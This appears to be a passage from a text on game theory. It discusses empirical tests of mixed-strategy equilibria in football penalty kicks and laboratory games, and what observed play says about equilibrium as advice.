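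A penalty kick in football reaches the goal in about a third of a second, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose examined 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002). They could not reject the prediction that kickers score equally often with shots to the left, right and middle. Most kickers appeared only a few times, which left little data to test for patterns over time.

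Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 kicks for *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). A kicker's natural side is the one to which they can kick more strongly, which for a right-footed player is their left. The percentages of kicks that resulted in a goal were as follows:

| | Goalkeeper goes to other side | Goalkeeper goes to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to other side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
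| **Kicker shoots to natural side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

If the goalkeeper goes to the natural side with probability *h*, the kicker scores equally often on both sides when

58.3 × (1 − h) + 95.0 × h = 92.9 × (1 − h) + 69.9 × h,

which gives *h* = 0.58. The same calculation for the goalkeeper gives a probability of about 0.61 that the kicker shoots to the natural side. Goalkeepers actually went there 58% of the time and kickers shot there 60% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players with at least 30 kicks each. Their success rates were generally consistent with equality, and their choices showed no pattern over time, so both predictions held.

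This is the best evidence that people can play a mixed equilibrium, but tests on individual players are weak. Suppose a kicker with true scoring rates of 85% on one side and 70% on the other has taken 15 kicks to each side. That difference is large for a professional, but it only equals the standard error of the comparison, so a test would usually miss it.

Equal success rates for a kicker's two sides are mainly evidence about goalkeepers, because how often the goalkeeper dives each way determines whether the two sides are equally good for the kicker. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are also maximin strategies, so a kicker who just wanted to be safe would choose each side as often as one who expected equilibrium play. We therefore can't learn from sport which strategy a player would choose in games where the two differ.

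Researchers disagree about whether athletes use this skill outside their sport. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in *Experientia Docet* (2008) that professional footballers played close to equilibrium in laboratory card games, while students did not. Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested footballers and professional poker and bridge players in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010) and found no such advantage. In *Does Experience Teach?*, published the same year, Wooders reanalysed the 2008 data and found that the footballers' choices also departed from equilibrium. Athletes probably learn the right odds for their own sport without learning a general method of finding them.

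### What behaviour can show about a norm

The implications for the norm depend on why people fail to play an equilibrium. The people who designed unworkable devices for the Prisoner's Dilemma made a mistake, and even a common mistake doesn't discredit the standard it violates. But the standard might be less useful as advice if few people can work out how to follow it.

If the unfavoured players in Istanbul preferred both players getting nothing to an unequal split, the money in the table did not measure their payoffs, and disobeying may have been their best choice. In that case the experiment tested a different game from the one in the table. But a theorist could explain any failure by supposing the right preferences, so this defence needs independent evidence. Cason and Sharma tested an explanation of this kind with a treatment in which a person received the robot's earnings, and the results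 counted against it.

Subjects who refused to commit to a device because they expected others to refuse were not making a mistake either. They were right about the others, and refusing was a best reply. When distrust keeps subjects from reaching the better equilibrium, that is evidence against the prediction that people will play it, but each subject's choice still seems sensible. Such results are a problem for anyone who recommends equilibrium to a single player without first considering what the others will do.

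Correctly predicting how people play doesn't by itself show how they should play. Under Duffy and Feltovich's good device, opponents obeyed often enough that a driver told to swerve could expect 4.99 from swerving and 4.49 from going straight. That is a reason to swerve only for someone who wants the higher expected payoff. The data give the probabilities, but they don't show that one should choose the best reply. Researchers also derive the predictions by assuming that players choose best replies, so records of what people do aren't an independent argument that they ought to do it.

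Even when a mixed equilibrium predicts play correctly, it gives a player even less guidance. If goalkeepers go to the natural side 58% of the time, a kicker scores about 80% of the time on either side, so the choice of side makes no difference to this kick, as in the game with a safe alternative. The reason to keep mixing is that future goalkeepers may study the kicker's record.

When the others aren't playing an equilibrium, advice to play one can lower a player's payoff. In Georgalos and colleagues' experiment, 22% of opponents committed and the rest played the Nash action. A subject advised to commit, because committing together is an equilibrium, would have had an expected payoff of about 2.0, compared with 2.9 from refusing. In O'Neill's card game, a column player who used the equilibrium odds would win 60% of the time against anyone, but could have won about 64% against the average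 row player by always playing the joker, at least until the row player noticed.

Anderson and colleagues' better serving strategies have the same limitation. They are best replies to how receivers have played so far, and a server who adopted one would give receivers a reason to change their play.
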